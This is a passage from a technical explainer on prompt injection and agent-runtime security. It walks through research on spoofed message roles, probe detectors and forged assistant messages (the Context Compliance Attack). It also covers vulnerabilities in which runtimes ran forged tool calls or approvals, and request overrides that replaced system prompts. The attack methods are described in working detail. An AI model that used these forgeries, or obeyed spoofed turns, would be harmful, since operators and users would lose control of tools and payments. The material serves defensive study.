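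Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed on fake structure. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about misleading content than about fake structure. These differences are suggestive, but the results changed with the wording of the question, and Edelman and colleagues do not claim that any model always uses the same mix of cues.

### Training against one cue

Developers can train a model on example injections until it stops following them. To find out how this training affects the cues a model uses, Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations. The tokens in user messages and tool messages came from different distributions, and the correct reply depended on which type of message came last.

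Training had three stages. In the first, pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers, and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens. The second stage introduced special tokens. In the third, half of the conversations included messages with content from the wrong role, and the model learned to reply according to the true role.

After the second stage, the model handled clean conversations almost perfectly and ignored fake structure, but user-like content in a tool message fooled it. The third stage made it resist such content but also accept fake structure. An attack combining both worked before and after the third stage, though slightly less often after it. The model's attention, which shows the earlier tokens it draws on, had moved from the content to the role names, but the model still did not distinguish real markers from fake ones.

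This is what the two-layer proof would suggest. The third stage rewarded the model for relying more on structure, which corresponds to a higher *w*. That stage contained no fake markers, so nothing in it favoured a lower *η*.

Edelman and colleagues then checked the result on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model that initially failed every attack in their test. They trained one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist fake markers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on attacks that were not in either copy's training data.

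| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Misleading content | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 |

Each copy learned to resist new attacks of the type it had trained on, but resisted the other type little better than before. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on both types might eliminate the attacks they describe, but they doubt that adding cases to the training data guarantees a robust rule. Their experiment does not settle this for commercial models, whose training covers far more than one question about who sent a message.

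### Measuring spoofing separately from harm

An agent may refuse an injected order because it recognises that the order did not come from the user, or because it objects to the task and would refuse it from anyone. Edelman and colleagues separated these reasons by adding a control to AgentDojo.

They used more than 100 random pairs of user tasks and attacker tasks for each model. In the control, the real user asked for the attacker's task after the agent had finished the first one. In the attack, the user never asked for it. The order came from a tool result, inside a forged exchange that made the earlier task look finished and a new user request appear to follow. The researchers then compared the two success rates:

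> spoofing ratio = success when injected ÷ success when the real user asks

The results below are for AgentDojo's office tasks, in percent, with the highest ratio first.

| Model | Injected | Real user asks (control) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 103.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2 | 46.9 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7 | 66.6 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
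| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0 | 34.8 | 63.1 |

GPT-5.4 carried out about half of the injected tasks and only slightly more of the same tasks when a real user requested them, so the forged request had nearly the same authority as a genuine one. The injected rate alone therefore makes the model look more resistant to attacks than it is. Claude Opus 5's ratio is above 100%, but the difference is within the margin of error, so it does not show that the model follows attackers more readily than users.

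The ratio is a poor measure of harm. Opus 5 has the highest ratio in the table, yet it carried out fewer injected tasks than Sonnet 5, which has one of the lowest. A model that refuses most dangerous requests from users will also refuse them from an attacker it has mistaken for a user. This protects the shop less, because customers are allowed to ask for refunds and a forged request would look like a normal one.

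To test this more directly, Edelman and colleagues built an environment that drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool of everyday requests, so the model had little reason to refuse the attacker's task for its content. The attack succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five of six models and 72.5% on the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was less resistant on AgentDojo, where its ratio was 96.3%.

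The main AgentDojo test gave the attacker unusual freedom because the researchers escaped none of the characters in the injected text. AgentDojo normally formats tool results in YAML, a data format that alters some characters. The attacker still could not create real special tokens. With the normal YAML format, GPT-5.4's ratio was 86.6%, but the researchers could not make the attack work on Opus 5. When they switched to JSON and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping helped, but how much depended on the format and the model.

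### Does style dominate?

Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides a message's real markers when the two conflict. Edelman and colleagues find that models combine cues and that the mix varies. Both groups find that cues under an attacker's control can outweigh the real markers, but they differ on whether style is the main cue in every model.

The probe experiments provide direct evidence that style affects the role a model perceives, but they compared style only with genuine markers, not forged ones. In the 1,000-attempt experiment, the wording of the order never changed, and success depended on the headers and declarations around it, which are closer to what Edelman and colleagues call structure. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that such declarations also affect the perceived role, and describe style as the dominant signal among several.

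Position is another such signal, and its effect seems to vary by model. In gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues found that text near the start of the input registered as a system message even without markers. A genuine system message that began 100 tokens later scored 5% on the same measure. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) studied conflicting instructions in 14 open-weight models. In every Qwen model, a policy placed first in the system or developer message lost most conflicts with later lines. In gpt-oss, it won most of the conflicts in which the model acted.

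A difference in language can help a model tell two sources apart. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared conflicts between instructions in the same language with conflicts between instructions in different languages. When the languages differed, 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often, with an average gain of 3.0 percentage points. Relative to same-language performance, the gain was under 1% for GPT models and about 16% for Mistral models. Models that follow the hierarchy weakly may therefore depend more on this cue.

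The studies of position and language measured which instruction a model followed, so they are only indirect evidence of how it identified the speaker. Together with the "Who Said What" results, they make it unlikely that one cue dominates in all models, though style does seem to dominate in the models and conversations that Ye and colleagues probed. A model that resists imitated style may still accept forged markers, so operators' tests should include attacks that combine the two.

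### Using a probe to detect spoofed roles

The agent runtime tracks the true role of every message, even when the model misidentifies it. Edelman and colleagues use this to build a detector that compares the true role with the one the model seems to have assigned. A mismatch, such as part of a tool result that the model seems to treat as the user's words, indicates a problem.

The first check tried was to ask the model who had sent each passage. This worked until the injection included a sentence telling the model to attribute everything to a tool. The check then caught almost none of the attacks on Gemma 4 31B and 25% of those on Qwen3.5-27B. It also required extra computation for every passage.

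A linear probe uses the model's internal activations, rather than its answers, to estimate whether each token belongs to a tool result. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on conversations with genuine role markers but random tokens for messages, so the content gave no clue to the role. The detector flags the whole result if even one token looks enough like user or assistant text, so an attacker cannot hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless material. The probe caught every injection in the test that had defeated the self-report method.

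On both models, the detector found more than 99% of successful injections without flagging any clean result. Edelman and colleagues counted an injection as successful if it fooled the model at least once in eight runs. Even the best of more than 100 probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues did worse. Those probes were trained on single messages, while the new ones were trained on whole conversations. Probes trained directly on examples of injections also did worse.

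The probe produced no false positives in 2,156 clean runs, but 1,516 of those runs came from the researchers' own test environment. Even if all the runs were a random sample of real work, the true false positive rate could still be about one in 700. Real tool results may also be harder to classify. For example, a support ticket can contain a genuine chat transcript, and the probe might misclassify the customer's side of it as a spoofed user message.

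In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), Gupta and Tembey of Operant AI, a security vendor, adapted the earlier probes of Ye and colleagues to detect injections in general and got much weaker results. They measured how strongly untrusted text registered as a system message. Their metric was AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random clean input, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The adapted probe scored 0.707 on a Qwen model and 0.770 on a Gemma model.

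The probe was better at detecting successful attacks than failed ones, scoring 0.822 versus 0.631 on the Qwen model and 0.802 versus 0.757 on Gemma. This fits the idea that role confusion contributes to a successful attack. The result is compatible with the near-perfect scores of Edelman and colleagues, who used a different probe and tested it only on spoofed roles.

The newer probe cannot detect an injection that changes the model's behavior without imitating another role. It would probably also miss much of the agent data injection that Choi and colleagues describe, because it would classify a false order record that looks like tool output as tool output. The reported tests used fixed attacks, so they do not show how well the probe would detect injections that an attacker repeatedly adjusts to evade it.

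Installing the detector also requires access to the model's activations. If the shop runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it can read the activations as the model processes each tool result. If it calls a hosted model through an ordinary API, it receives only the output and must rely on the provider to run a probe, as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.

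## Forged messages, tool calls and approvals in the conversation history

A detector that compares a message's true role with the role a model assigns to it needs a reliable record of the true role. The shop's server has that record only if it stores the conversation itself. If the browser keeps the transcript and resends it each turn, a customer can edit it first. If the server then forwards the transcript unchecked, the customer's forged messages reach the model with genuine role markers.

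The model may treat a forged assistant message as its own earlier decision. Forged tool calls and approvals target the agent runtime, which may carry out the action without calling the model.

### Invented assistant messages

*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes a simple attack of this type, the Context Compliance Attack. The attacker starts a conversation on a restricted subject, then forges an assistant reply that discusses the subject and offers to provide the restricted details. The attacker's next message accepts the offer. The model receives a conversation in which the assistant has already agreed to help, and tends to continue in the same way.

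In the shop, a customer could forge an assistant message in which the agent claims to have reviewed photographs of the kettle and offers a full refund despite the thirty-day limit. The customer's only genuine message would be "yes".

Russinovich and Salem, of Microsoft, tried the attack on 11 harmful tasks, such as writing ransomware. They gave each model five attempts at each task, counted a success if any attempt produced the restricted content, and checked the outputs by hand. Every model except Llama 2 was vulnerable, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and most successes came on the first attempt. Once a model had given restricted information on one subject, it seemed more willing to discuss related ones.

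Russinovich and Salem counted the best of five attempts, which makes the attack look more reliable than it is, and they did not report how the models answered the same requests without the invented reply. Developers have since replaced all of these models. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often the attack would work today. The architectural finding should stay relevant for longer, because it concerns who writes the conversation history and would apply to any model that is influenced by its own earlier messages.

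Russinovich wrote in Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, that Copilot and ChatGPT were not susceptible because they keep conversations on their servers. GPT-4o, which ChatGPT offered at the time, was among the models that were vulnerable in the test, so exposure depended on the product as well as the model.

When the server stores the conversation history, the browser sends only the new message and a conversation ID. The server looks up the earlier messages, so the customer has no field in which to write an assistant message. The server must also check that the conversation belongs to that customer. For agents on Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* leaves this check to the operator because the service does not record which user owns which session. A customer can still type a fake exchange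 inside their own message, which is the forged-boundary attack again.

Storing every conversation costs money, so Russinovich and Salem suggest cryptographic signatures as a more scalable alternative. The provider would sign the history with a secret key and reject any history whose signature did not match. Neither storage nor signatures help when attackers run an open-weight model themselves, because they control everything the model receives. The model itself would have to verify signatures while processing its input, which would require changing its architecture.

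A signature can show that the server produced a history, but an old history also has a valid signature. A customer could save the transcript before receiving a refund and send it back afterwards, and the model would see no sign that the shop had already paid. The refund function therefore needs to check the shop's payment records, whatever the transcript contains.

Microsoft also recommends filtering the model's input and output. Filters can catch a recipe for a dangerous substance because its content is recognisable. They are less likely to catch the invented refund offer, because a genuine offer would look the same.

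### Histories that displace the system prompt

A history supplied by the caller can also remove the operator's rules. Pydantic AI is a Python framework for building agents. According to Pydantic's *Messages and chat history*, the framework does not generate a new system prompt when an application passes it a non-empty history, on the assumption that the history already contains one. If the shop's browser returns only the user and assistant messages, the agent loses its refund rules on the second turn, even if the customer did nothing wrong.

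Pydantic provides an add-on, `ReinjectSystemPrompt`, that restores the configured prompt when it is missing. Developers can instead put the rules in the agent's `instructions`, which the framework sends with every request.

If the first request in a history contains a system message, Pydantic AI moves it to the provider's top-level system field. A server that loads a caller's history in the framework's own format without removing the system messages could therefore let the caller write the agent's rules. The server should remove any system message that arrives from a browser before adding its own.

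Operators sometimes need to change the rules partway through a conversation. Some APIs accept a system message at that point. For most other models, Pydantic AI puts the operator's text in a user message, inside a tag that marks it as a system instruction, and explains the tag in the system prompt. A user can type a similar tag, so the framework adds a note for the model that the user wrote it.

Pydantic tested this on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model followed an imitation tag typed by the user in 10 of 24 runs when the framework used tagged blocks, and in 16 of 24 when it used the API's native system role. It did not follow imitations in tool results under either method. The tests used fixed scenarios and few runs, and Pydantic presents the results as comparisons between methods rather than estimates of real-world rates. Still, they show that using the native system role does not by itself stop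 a model from obeying an imitation tag typed by the user.

### What providers check in a resent history

According to Pydantic, providers reject a request if its history contains a tool call with no result or a result with no call. This checks whether the history is consistent, so a caller who invents both the call and the result can pass it.

Pydantic AI relies on this for a legitimate purpose. If an agent crashes before a tool returns, the framework writes a substitute result so that the provider will accept the history. The substitute tells the model that the call was interrupted. The provider cannot distinguish it from the tool's own output or from a result that a customer invented.

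Reasoning has stronger protection. Some providers sign the reasoning their models produce, so Pydantic AI returns it to them unaltered. Some models also tie their reasoning to the exact conversation that produced it, so removing an earlier instruction counts as an edit. Pydantic measured the effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 in two runs of five steps each. The conversation lost 20 blocks of earlier reasoning when the framework left old instructions out of later requests, and none when the framework only added to the history.

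Signed reasoning makes it hard for a caller to forge entries in the field reserved for reasoning. Ordinary assistant messages lack this protection. Anthropic's API, for example, accepts assistant turns that Claude never wrote. Signatures also don't stop the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested, which was placed in a user message or a web page and worked because of its style. The application still has to establish where the rest of the history came from.

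### Tool calls that no model requested

In the kettle example, the model writes a refund call and the runtime executes it. An attacker who can send a call directly to the runtime doesn't need to manipulate the model. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of Stealth, presented several flaws of this type, under the name CoreBreak, at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that runtimes from AWS, Google and Vercel accepted data formatted as a tool call or approval as genuine without checking that a model had produced it. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so the system prompt and content filters had no effect.

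The attacks required very different kinds of access. In the table, a CVE number is an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Limit on impact | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore harness (CVE-2026-18830) | Permission to call the harness | Tools configured on that harness | Server-side change, in place by 31 July 2026 |
| Google ADK, forged confirmation (CVE-2026-18236) | A way to add or alter events in the session history | Tools the application could already run | Version 2.5.0, 16 July 2026 |
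| Google ADK, resumable mode (no CVE) | A way to submit a user event containing a function call | Registered tools, in a mode that is off by default | Version 2.5.0, 16 July 2026 |
| Vercel harness for Codex (CVE-2026-64650) | Code already running in a Linux sandbox during an active session | Tools the host made available to the session | Version 1.0.29, 10 July 2026 |
| Vercel harness for OpenCode (CVE-2026-64651) | The same | The same | Version 1.0.28, 10 July 2026 |

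#### AWS AgentCore

The AgentCore harness is a managed agent runtime. The operator chooses the tools, and AWS runs the event loop that calls the model and executes its tool calls. AWS's *HarnessContentBlock* defines a tool-use block as a request from the model, but the API also accepted such blocks from callers. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the last message in a request contained one, the event loop could run the named tool without calling the model.

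If the shop used this service, someone with permission to call the harness could have named the refund tool and chosen the amount. The rules in the system prompt would not have prevented this. A harness with only the lookup tool would have exposed order records but no payments. The flaw received a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

AWS fixed it by rejecting tool-use blocks in the final message before they reach the event loop, and operators did not have to do anything. AWS's current guide, *Security and access controls*, also describes a stronger check for functions that the caller's own application runs. The harness stores the model's call in the session, and the application later sends back only the result. A result that does not match a stored call cannot resume the function. According to *CoreBreak*, a practitioner's blog post on trackr.live, an earlier version of the documentation had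 the caller send back both the call and the result. With the call stored on the server, the harness no longer depends on the caller's copy.

According to AWS, authentication is the only security layer the harness adds between the caller and the isolated machine where the agent runs. AWS takes responsibility for validating the structure of a harness request, but customers must validate its contents.

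Operators who run their own agent code on AgentCore Runtime, without the harness, don't get this protection. Their code has to check that the prompt is a string and reject any tool-use blocks. According to trackr.live, a common line of code doesn't check the prompt's type, so a caller can send a list of content blocks instead of a string, and the code passes the list to the agent. The line looks safe because it supplies a default greeting when the prompt is missing.

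#### Google's forged confirmations

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a developer require a person's confirmation before a tool runs. According to trackr.live, ADK pauses the tool call and issues a confirmation request with an identifier. The approver's application then returns a response with the same identifier and a field marking the call as confirmed.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, when ADK received the response, it did not check that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool required confirmation, or that the arguments matched the original call. An attacker who could write to the session history could forge a confirmation for a call the model had never made. They could also alter a genuine one, for example by approving a refund of 2,000 dollars when the model had requested 20.

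Version 2.5.0 added the missing checks. *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source software flaws, lists every earlier release as affected. But upgrading does not repair old records. As trackr.live points out, an approval logged before the fix does not prove that the tool ran with the arguments the approver saw. To audit past refunds, a shop would have to compare its approvals with its payment records.

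Google gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3, assuming that the attacker needs no account or other privileges. That is true only for applications that let an outsider write to the session history, so the score fits the worst case better than the typical one. NVD has not published its own score.

The flaw in resumable mode, which lets an agent stop and continue later, is separate. In this mode, ADK accepted user-written events that contained function calls and could then run any registered tool the user named. ADK now rejects function calls in user-written messages. Ingber and Ivgi told The Hacker News that Google issued no CVE for this flaw because the mode is new and off by default. An operator who tracks vulnerabilities only by CVE number could miss it, although the same upgrade fixes both flaws.

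#### Vercel's sandbox relay

Vercel's flaws had the same underlying weakness, although they did not involve the conversation history. Its harness packages run the coding agents Codex and OpenCode inside a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. The host outside the sandbox can offer the agents tools such as secret lookups and deployments, and a relay passes their tool calls to it.

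The relay trusted any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. A program can include that path in its own command line, so the check did not verify which program was calling. The Hacker News reported that malicious code in the sandbox could use the host's tools without a model requesting it. That code might have come from a software dependency or a build script.

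The patched relay accepts a request only if it matches a short-lived, single-use authorization for the exact tool and input in a model's output. This ties every execution to a particular model output, which checking a message's form or a process's name cannot do. It does not protect against prompt injection, because a model that follows an injected instruction produces a genuine tool call.

The public records for the two Vercel flaws contain errors. The Hacker News found that the Codex entry names the OpenCode package in its description, and that the OpenCode entry gives two different fixed versions. Operators should use the versions in Vercel's GitHub advisories, which are also listed in the table.

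#### Looking for past attacks

None of the CoreBreak advisories addresses whether anyone exploited the flaws before the fixes. Ingber and Ivgi told The Hacker News that they had given their demonstration code only to the vendors.

Operators can check an agent's logs for signs of forged tool calls, and trackr.live recommends flagging any tool execution that has no model call before it in the same turn. A simple version of this rule checks whether the first tool execution in each request comes after the first model call. It would catch an attack that skips the model from the start, but it would miss a call forged later in the request, after the model has run.

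Poor logging causes further errors. If the system fails to record a model call, a normal tool execution looks like an attack. If the search uses the wrong name for tool executions, it finds nothing and the agent appears safe. The operator should test the rule on a log known to contain both model calls and tool executions.

### Why Strands still runs tool calls from history

AWS built the AgentCore harness on Strands Agents, an open-source framework, according to Ingber and Ivgi. If the latest message contains a tool call, the Python version of Strands Agents skips the model and runs the call directly. The project's release notes listed this as a new feature, so it was deliberate. In April 2026, a contributor warned that outsiders could use the shortcut to run tools, and proposed removing it. The project closed the proposal on 19 June without adopting it. The Hacker News confirmed that the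 code was still there on 5 August.

Ingber and Ivgi said AWS told them the behaviour was the customer's responsibility and that it would change the documentation instead of the code. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now warns developers that whoever writes the final tool call chooses the tool and its arguments. It tells them to build the history from their own application's records.

The argument for keeping the behaviour is that an interrupted agent needs a way to continue. If it stopped after the model requested a tool but before the tool ran, calling the model again would waste money and might produce a different request. Pydantic AI has a similar feature. According to its documentation, the framework runs any unanswered tool calls at the end of a history if the application supplies no new user message. A framework also receives the history as a list from the application, and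 the list alone cannot be used to verify who wrote each entry. trackr.live makes this point in defence of Strands, and argues that the vulnerability is in any application that puts a caller's messages into the list.

However, developers can use the feature safely only if they know about it. AWS treated the same behaviour as a vulnerability when it appeared in its own service. If the harness is built on Strands, as the researchers say, AWS's own engineers exposed the shortcut to callers, and other developers could easily do the same. Strands also has a narrower code path, just above the shortcut, that restores a tool call the agent stored before an interruption. This suggests that the framework could resume at least some interrupted agents without trusting whatever appears in the latest message.

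The stronger case is for making the shortcut opt-in. Applications that resume from trusted storage could still use it, and others would not have to defend against a feature they never use. But the current behaviour does not make every Strands application vulnerable. An attacker cannot supply the tool call if the shop's server passes the agent only a string of customer text and nobody else can write to the stored history.

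For applications that must accept a caller's history, Strands Agents provides code that removes tool calls from the end of it. The code has to repeat the check after each removal. Otherwise, if the last two messages each contain only a tool call, removing the last one leaves the other at the end, where the framework would run it. A simpler alternative, offered by trackr.live, is to reject any history that contains a tool call from the caller.

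Removing tool calls does not make the rest of the history trustworthy, because a caller can still invent a tool result, such as an order record showing that the kettle arrived yesterday. The runtime will not execute anything because of this record, but the model may request a refund based on it. This has the same effect as the agent data injection that Choi and colleagues studied, but the attacker does not have to imitate the tool's punctuation.

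### Signed approvals in Vercel's AI SDK

Vercel's AI SDK is a toolkit for building AI applications in JavaScript and TypeScript. Vercel's *Tool Approvals* explains that in the SDK's usual chat design, the server doesn't store the conversation between requests and rebuilds it from what the browser sends. Vercel therefore describes the history as client-controlled input. This is a problem for tools that need a person's approval, because the approval also passes through the browser.

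An approved refund takes two requests. In the first, the model calls the refund tool, and the server returns an approval request instead of running the tool. The person approves or denies the refund, and the browser adds that answer to the messages. In the second request, the server finds the approval in the history and runs the tool.

Before June 2026, the server accepted tool approvals in the client's conversation history without checking them. Vercel's *ai@6.0.202*, the release notes for the fix, explains that a client could forge an assistant message containing a tool call that already appeared approved, and the server would run the tool with the client's arguments. Vercel credited Claude and Anthropic's security team in the fix, according to The Hacker News. Ingber and Ivgi attributed the finding to Anthropic's Mythos model.

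#### What the signature covers

The fix includes an optional signature called an HMAC, a short code that the server computes from some data and a secret key. Anyone without the key has no practical way to compute the right code for new data. In outline, the server does the following when it issues an approval request:

```text
payload   = encode(tool name, tool call ID, arguments)
signature = HMAC(secret key, payload)
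```

When the approval comes back, the server recomputes the signature from the tool name, call ID and arguments in the history. If the customer has changed the refund from $20 to $2,000, the signatures do not match, and the server rejects the approval before the tool runs. It also rejects an approval with no signature.

Developers have to turn this on by supplying a key in the `experimental_toolApprovalSecret` setting. Without it, a client can still forge an approval for any arguments that pass the server's other checks. Every server that might handle the conversation needs the same key. If the operator replaces the key while an approval is pending, the server will reject the approval even if it is genuine, according to Vercel's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError*.

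The signature shows that the server issued the approval request for this tool call, but not who approved it. Vercel lists only the tool name, call ID and arguments as signed data, and the browser supplies the answer. If the shop sends the approval request to the customer's own browser, the customer can approve the refund without forging anything. A manager's approval has to come through a session in which the server has verified that the person is a manager.

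The listed data also has no expiry time, so a customer could reuse a genuine approval. To prevent this, a refund function should record each call ID it has completed and reject any repeat.

#### Why the server checks the schema and policy again

Even when the signature is valid, the server again checks the arguments against the tool's schema, which defines the permitted fields and types. It also reapplies the approval policy, because the action may no longer be allowed. For example, the shop might have withdrawn an employee's permission to issue refunds after the server sent the approval request. The signature would still match, but Vercel lets a denial under the current policy override it.

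For servers without a key, these checks are the only protection against a forged approval, and they are only partial. They block a refund with a negative amount if the schema forbids it, and any tool that the policy denies outright. But they don't block a $2,000 refund if the policy allows that amount with approval, because the forged history contains an approval.

Some schemas also change their input, for example by converting text to a number or removing an unused field. Repeating such a conversion could produce arguments that differ from those the person saw. The SDK therefore keeps the original input, converts it again when the approval comes back, and rejects the call if the result differs from the approved version. The original input, including any fields the schema removed, goes to the browser with the approval request, so developers can't rely on a schema to hide confidential data.

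The approval system covers only tools that the SDK runs. It does not check tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as the provider's web search.

#### Two approvals with the same bytes

An HMAC is computed over a sequence of bytes, so the server must first combine the tool name, call ID and arguments into a single sequence. Until July 2026, the SDK joined these fields with newline characters. According to Vercel's *ai@7.0.36*, a tool name or call ID could also contain a newline, so the joined text did not show which newlines were separators.

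The following example uses harmless values and assumes that the fields appear in the order shown. The symbol ⏎ stands for a newline.

```text
Approval A:  name = "tea"        call ID = "cup⏎saucer"   arguments = "{}"
Approval B:  name = "tea⏎cup"    call ID = "saucer"       arguments = "{}"
```

A joined:    tea⏎cup⏎saucer⏎{}
B joined:    tea⏎cup⏎saucer⏎{}
```

The two approvals name different tools and have different call IDs, but their bytes are identical, so their signatures match under any key. If the server signed approval A, a client could present approval B with the same signature, and the server would accept the signature as valid. The error was in the data passed to the HMAC, not in the HMAC itself.

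Joining three fields with newlines takes two separators. If the joined text contains *n* newlines, any two of them could be the separators, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible readings. The example has three newlines and therefore three readings, while a text with exactly two newlines has only one.

This would probably have been difficult to exploit. An attacker would have needed a genuinely signed approval with a newline in one of its fields, and the alternative reading of that approval would have had to name a real tool and pass the schema and policy checks. Vercel's release notes describe the possible confusion but report no attack.

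The repair encodes the fields as JSON, which puts each one in quotation marks and writes a newline inside a field as a backslash followed by the letter n:

```text
A encoded:   ["tea","cup\nsaucer","{}"]
B encoded:   ["tea\ncup","saucer","{}"]
```

This encoding is injective, meaning that two different sets of fields never produce the same bytes. Vercel also added a prefix that identifies the format version, so a signature made for one format cannot pass as a signature for another.

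An approval might be pending when the operator upgrades, so the new version still accepts signatures in the old format if none of the fields contains a newline. In that case, every newline in the joined text is a separator, so the old signature can match only one approval.

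## Request fields that replace the system prompt, switch off checks or change sampling

A signed approval protects the arguments of one refund, but not the settings that the shop's server sends to the model with every request, such as the system prompt, model name and temperature. A customer can change these settings if the server copies fields from the browser's request into its own configuration without choosing which ones to accept. This is called mass assignment, and developers usually introduce it for convenience. To let the browser choose the reply language, for example, they could copy only that field, but copying the whole object takes one line of code and keeps working when the website adds another option.

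### Merging the shop's settings with a customer's

Suppose the shop's server sets a system prompt and a maximum reply length, and leaves the temperature at the provider's default. A customer edits the browser's request to include all three fields. The server merges the two sets of settings into one object, and when a field appears in both, the value merged last replaces the earlier one.

| Field | Shop's value | Customer's value | Result if the customer's settings go last | Result if the shop's settings go last |
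|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Refund within 30 days | Refund any order | Refund any order | Refund within 30 days |
| `max_output_tokens` | 800 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| `temperature` | Not set | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Merging the shop's settings last protects the system prompt and the token limit, but not the temperature, because the shop doesn't set a temperature that would overwrite the customer's.

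If *S* is the set of fields the server sets and *C* is the set the caller sends, the caller controls the following fields in the final request:

```text
Caller's settings merged last:   C
Server's settings merged last:   C ∖ S    (fields in C that are not in S)
Allowlist A of accepted fields:  C ∩ A    (fields in C that are also in A)
```

The set *C* ∖ *S* can include OpenAI's `instructions` field if the shop puts its rules in a developer message and never sets that field. A customer can then use it to add a second system prompt, even when the shop's settings go last. The set also grows whenever the provider adds a field to its API, even if nobody at the shop has changed any code. With an allowlist, a new field has no effect until a developer accepts it.

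### Flowise's override setting

Flowise is a tool for building LLM applications, which it calls chatflows, by dragging components onto a screen and connecting them. Other programs can send messages to a chatflow through the Prediction API, and a website can embed the chatflow as a chat window. Both routes accept an `overrideConfig` object, which changes the chatflow's configuration for that one request.

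Before version 2.1.4, Flowise accepted these overrides by default. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-5cph-wvm9-45gj* (November 2024) describes the feature as intentional but says it should have been strongly protected and off by default. A caller could take full control of the prompts, including the system prompt, and extract data and variables from the server. They could also crash the server, make it send requests to addresses of their choice, or run code on it in a sandbox they could escape.

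The flaw received a CVE number much later. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-58351* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute in June 2026, adds that Flowise had no list of permitted variables. GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10, assuming that the attacker already has high privileges, while INCIBE rates it at 9.8 on the same kind of scale. The higher score seems more accurate for a public chatflow, because anyone who can open the chat window can send an override. Both records describe the effects as "self-targeted", meaning that one caller's overrides did not carry over to other users.

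Flowise 2.1.4 turned overrides off by default. According to Flowise's *v2.1.4 Migration Guide*, an operator who wants them must enable the feature and then switch on each field that callers may change. The protection from this allowlist depends on which fields the operator includes. The guide's example request overrides `systemMessage`, the system prompt. An operator who copied the example for a public chatflow would let strangers change the most sensitive field in the request.

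Overrides have legitimate uses. GCVE's *GHSA-CVRR-QHGW-2MM6* (2026), a copy of a later advisory, lists several, including passing in a customer's name, keeping a separate conversation for each user and testing different prompts. In most of these cases, the operator's own server should choose the values, since it can identify the logged-in user. That server and an anonymous browser use the same request format, so Flowise can't determine from the fields alone whether to trust them.

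#### A file exception that skipped the permission check

In April 2026, an advisory in GCVE's database described CVE-2026-41268, a way around the new switches. Before applying an override, Flowise checked whether the operator had enabled that field. It skipped this check for uploaded files, which it recognised by a keyword in the value.

The exception had three errors. The code looked for the keyword anywhere in the text, not only at the start. It did not check that the field was meant to hold a file. And when it found the keyword, it skipped the permission check. A caller could therefore put the keyword in any field's value, and Flowise would accept a change the operator had never enabled.

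One such field held the settings of an MCP server, an outside tool supplier that the shop might use for parcel tracking. These settings can include environment variables for the program that Flowise starts. Flowise blocked three dangerous variables by name but missed another that let the caller run code before the program started. The code ran with full administrator rights inside Flowise's container. The blocklist failed, like the server-last merge, because it protected only the names a developer had thought of.

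NVD's *CVE-2026-41268* (2026) overstates the exposure by saying the attack needs no authentication or knowledge of the instance. According to GCVE's copy of the advisory, the operator must have turned overrides on, made the chatflow public and included an MCP tool in it, and the attacker's request must name the chatflow. Version 3.1.0 fixed the flaw.

#### Two merges that ignored the switch

A flaw added to NVD's database on 4 August 2026 affected Flowise even when the operator had left overrides off. Corgea's *Flowise*, a security vendor's copy of the advisory, traces it to two places in the code that the 2.1.4 fix had missed. The function that changes a component's settings applied overrides only if the operator had switched them on. But Flowise also built two internal objects describing the current conversation, and in both it merged the caller's whole `overrideConfig` last, without checking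 the operator's switch.

A caller could overwrite the conversation identifier, session identifier and history. With another person's conversation identifier, a caller could read what the chatflow remembered of that conversation and add messages to it, so the effects were no longer limited to the caller. A caller could also supply an invented history, including a message with the system role, which has the same effect as sending an edited transcript from a browser. Some chatflows insert values from these objects into web addresses or database queries, and a caller could choose those values too.

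An attacker needs only a public chatflow to invent a history, but reading someone else's conversation requires that person's identifier, a long random value that an outsider can't easily guess. NVD's *CVE-2026-69258* lists a severity score of 8.8, assigned by GitHub, and 3.1.3 as the first safe version.

The advisory proposes building each object from named properties instead of merging in the caller's object. If an integration needs some of the caller's values, the code should copy only those on a fixed list that never includes the conversation identifiers or the history.

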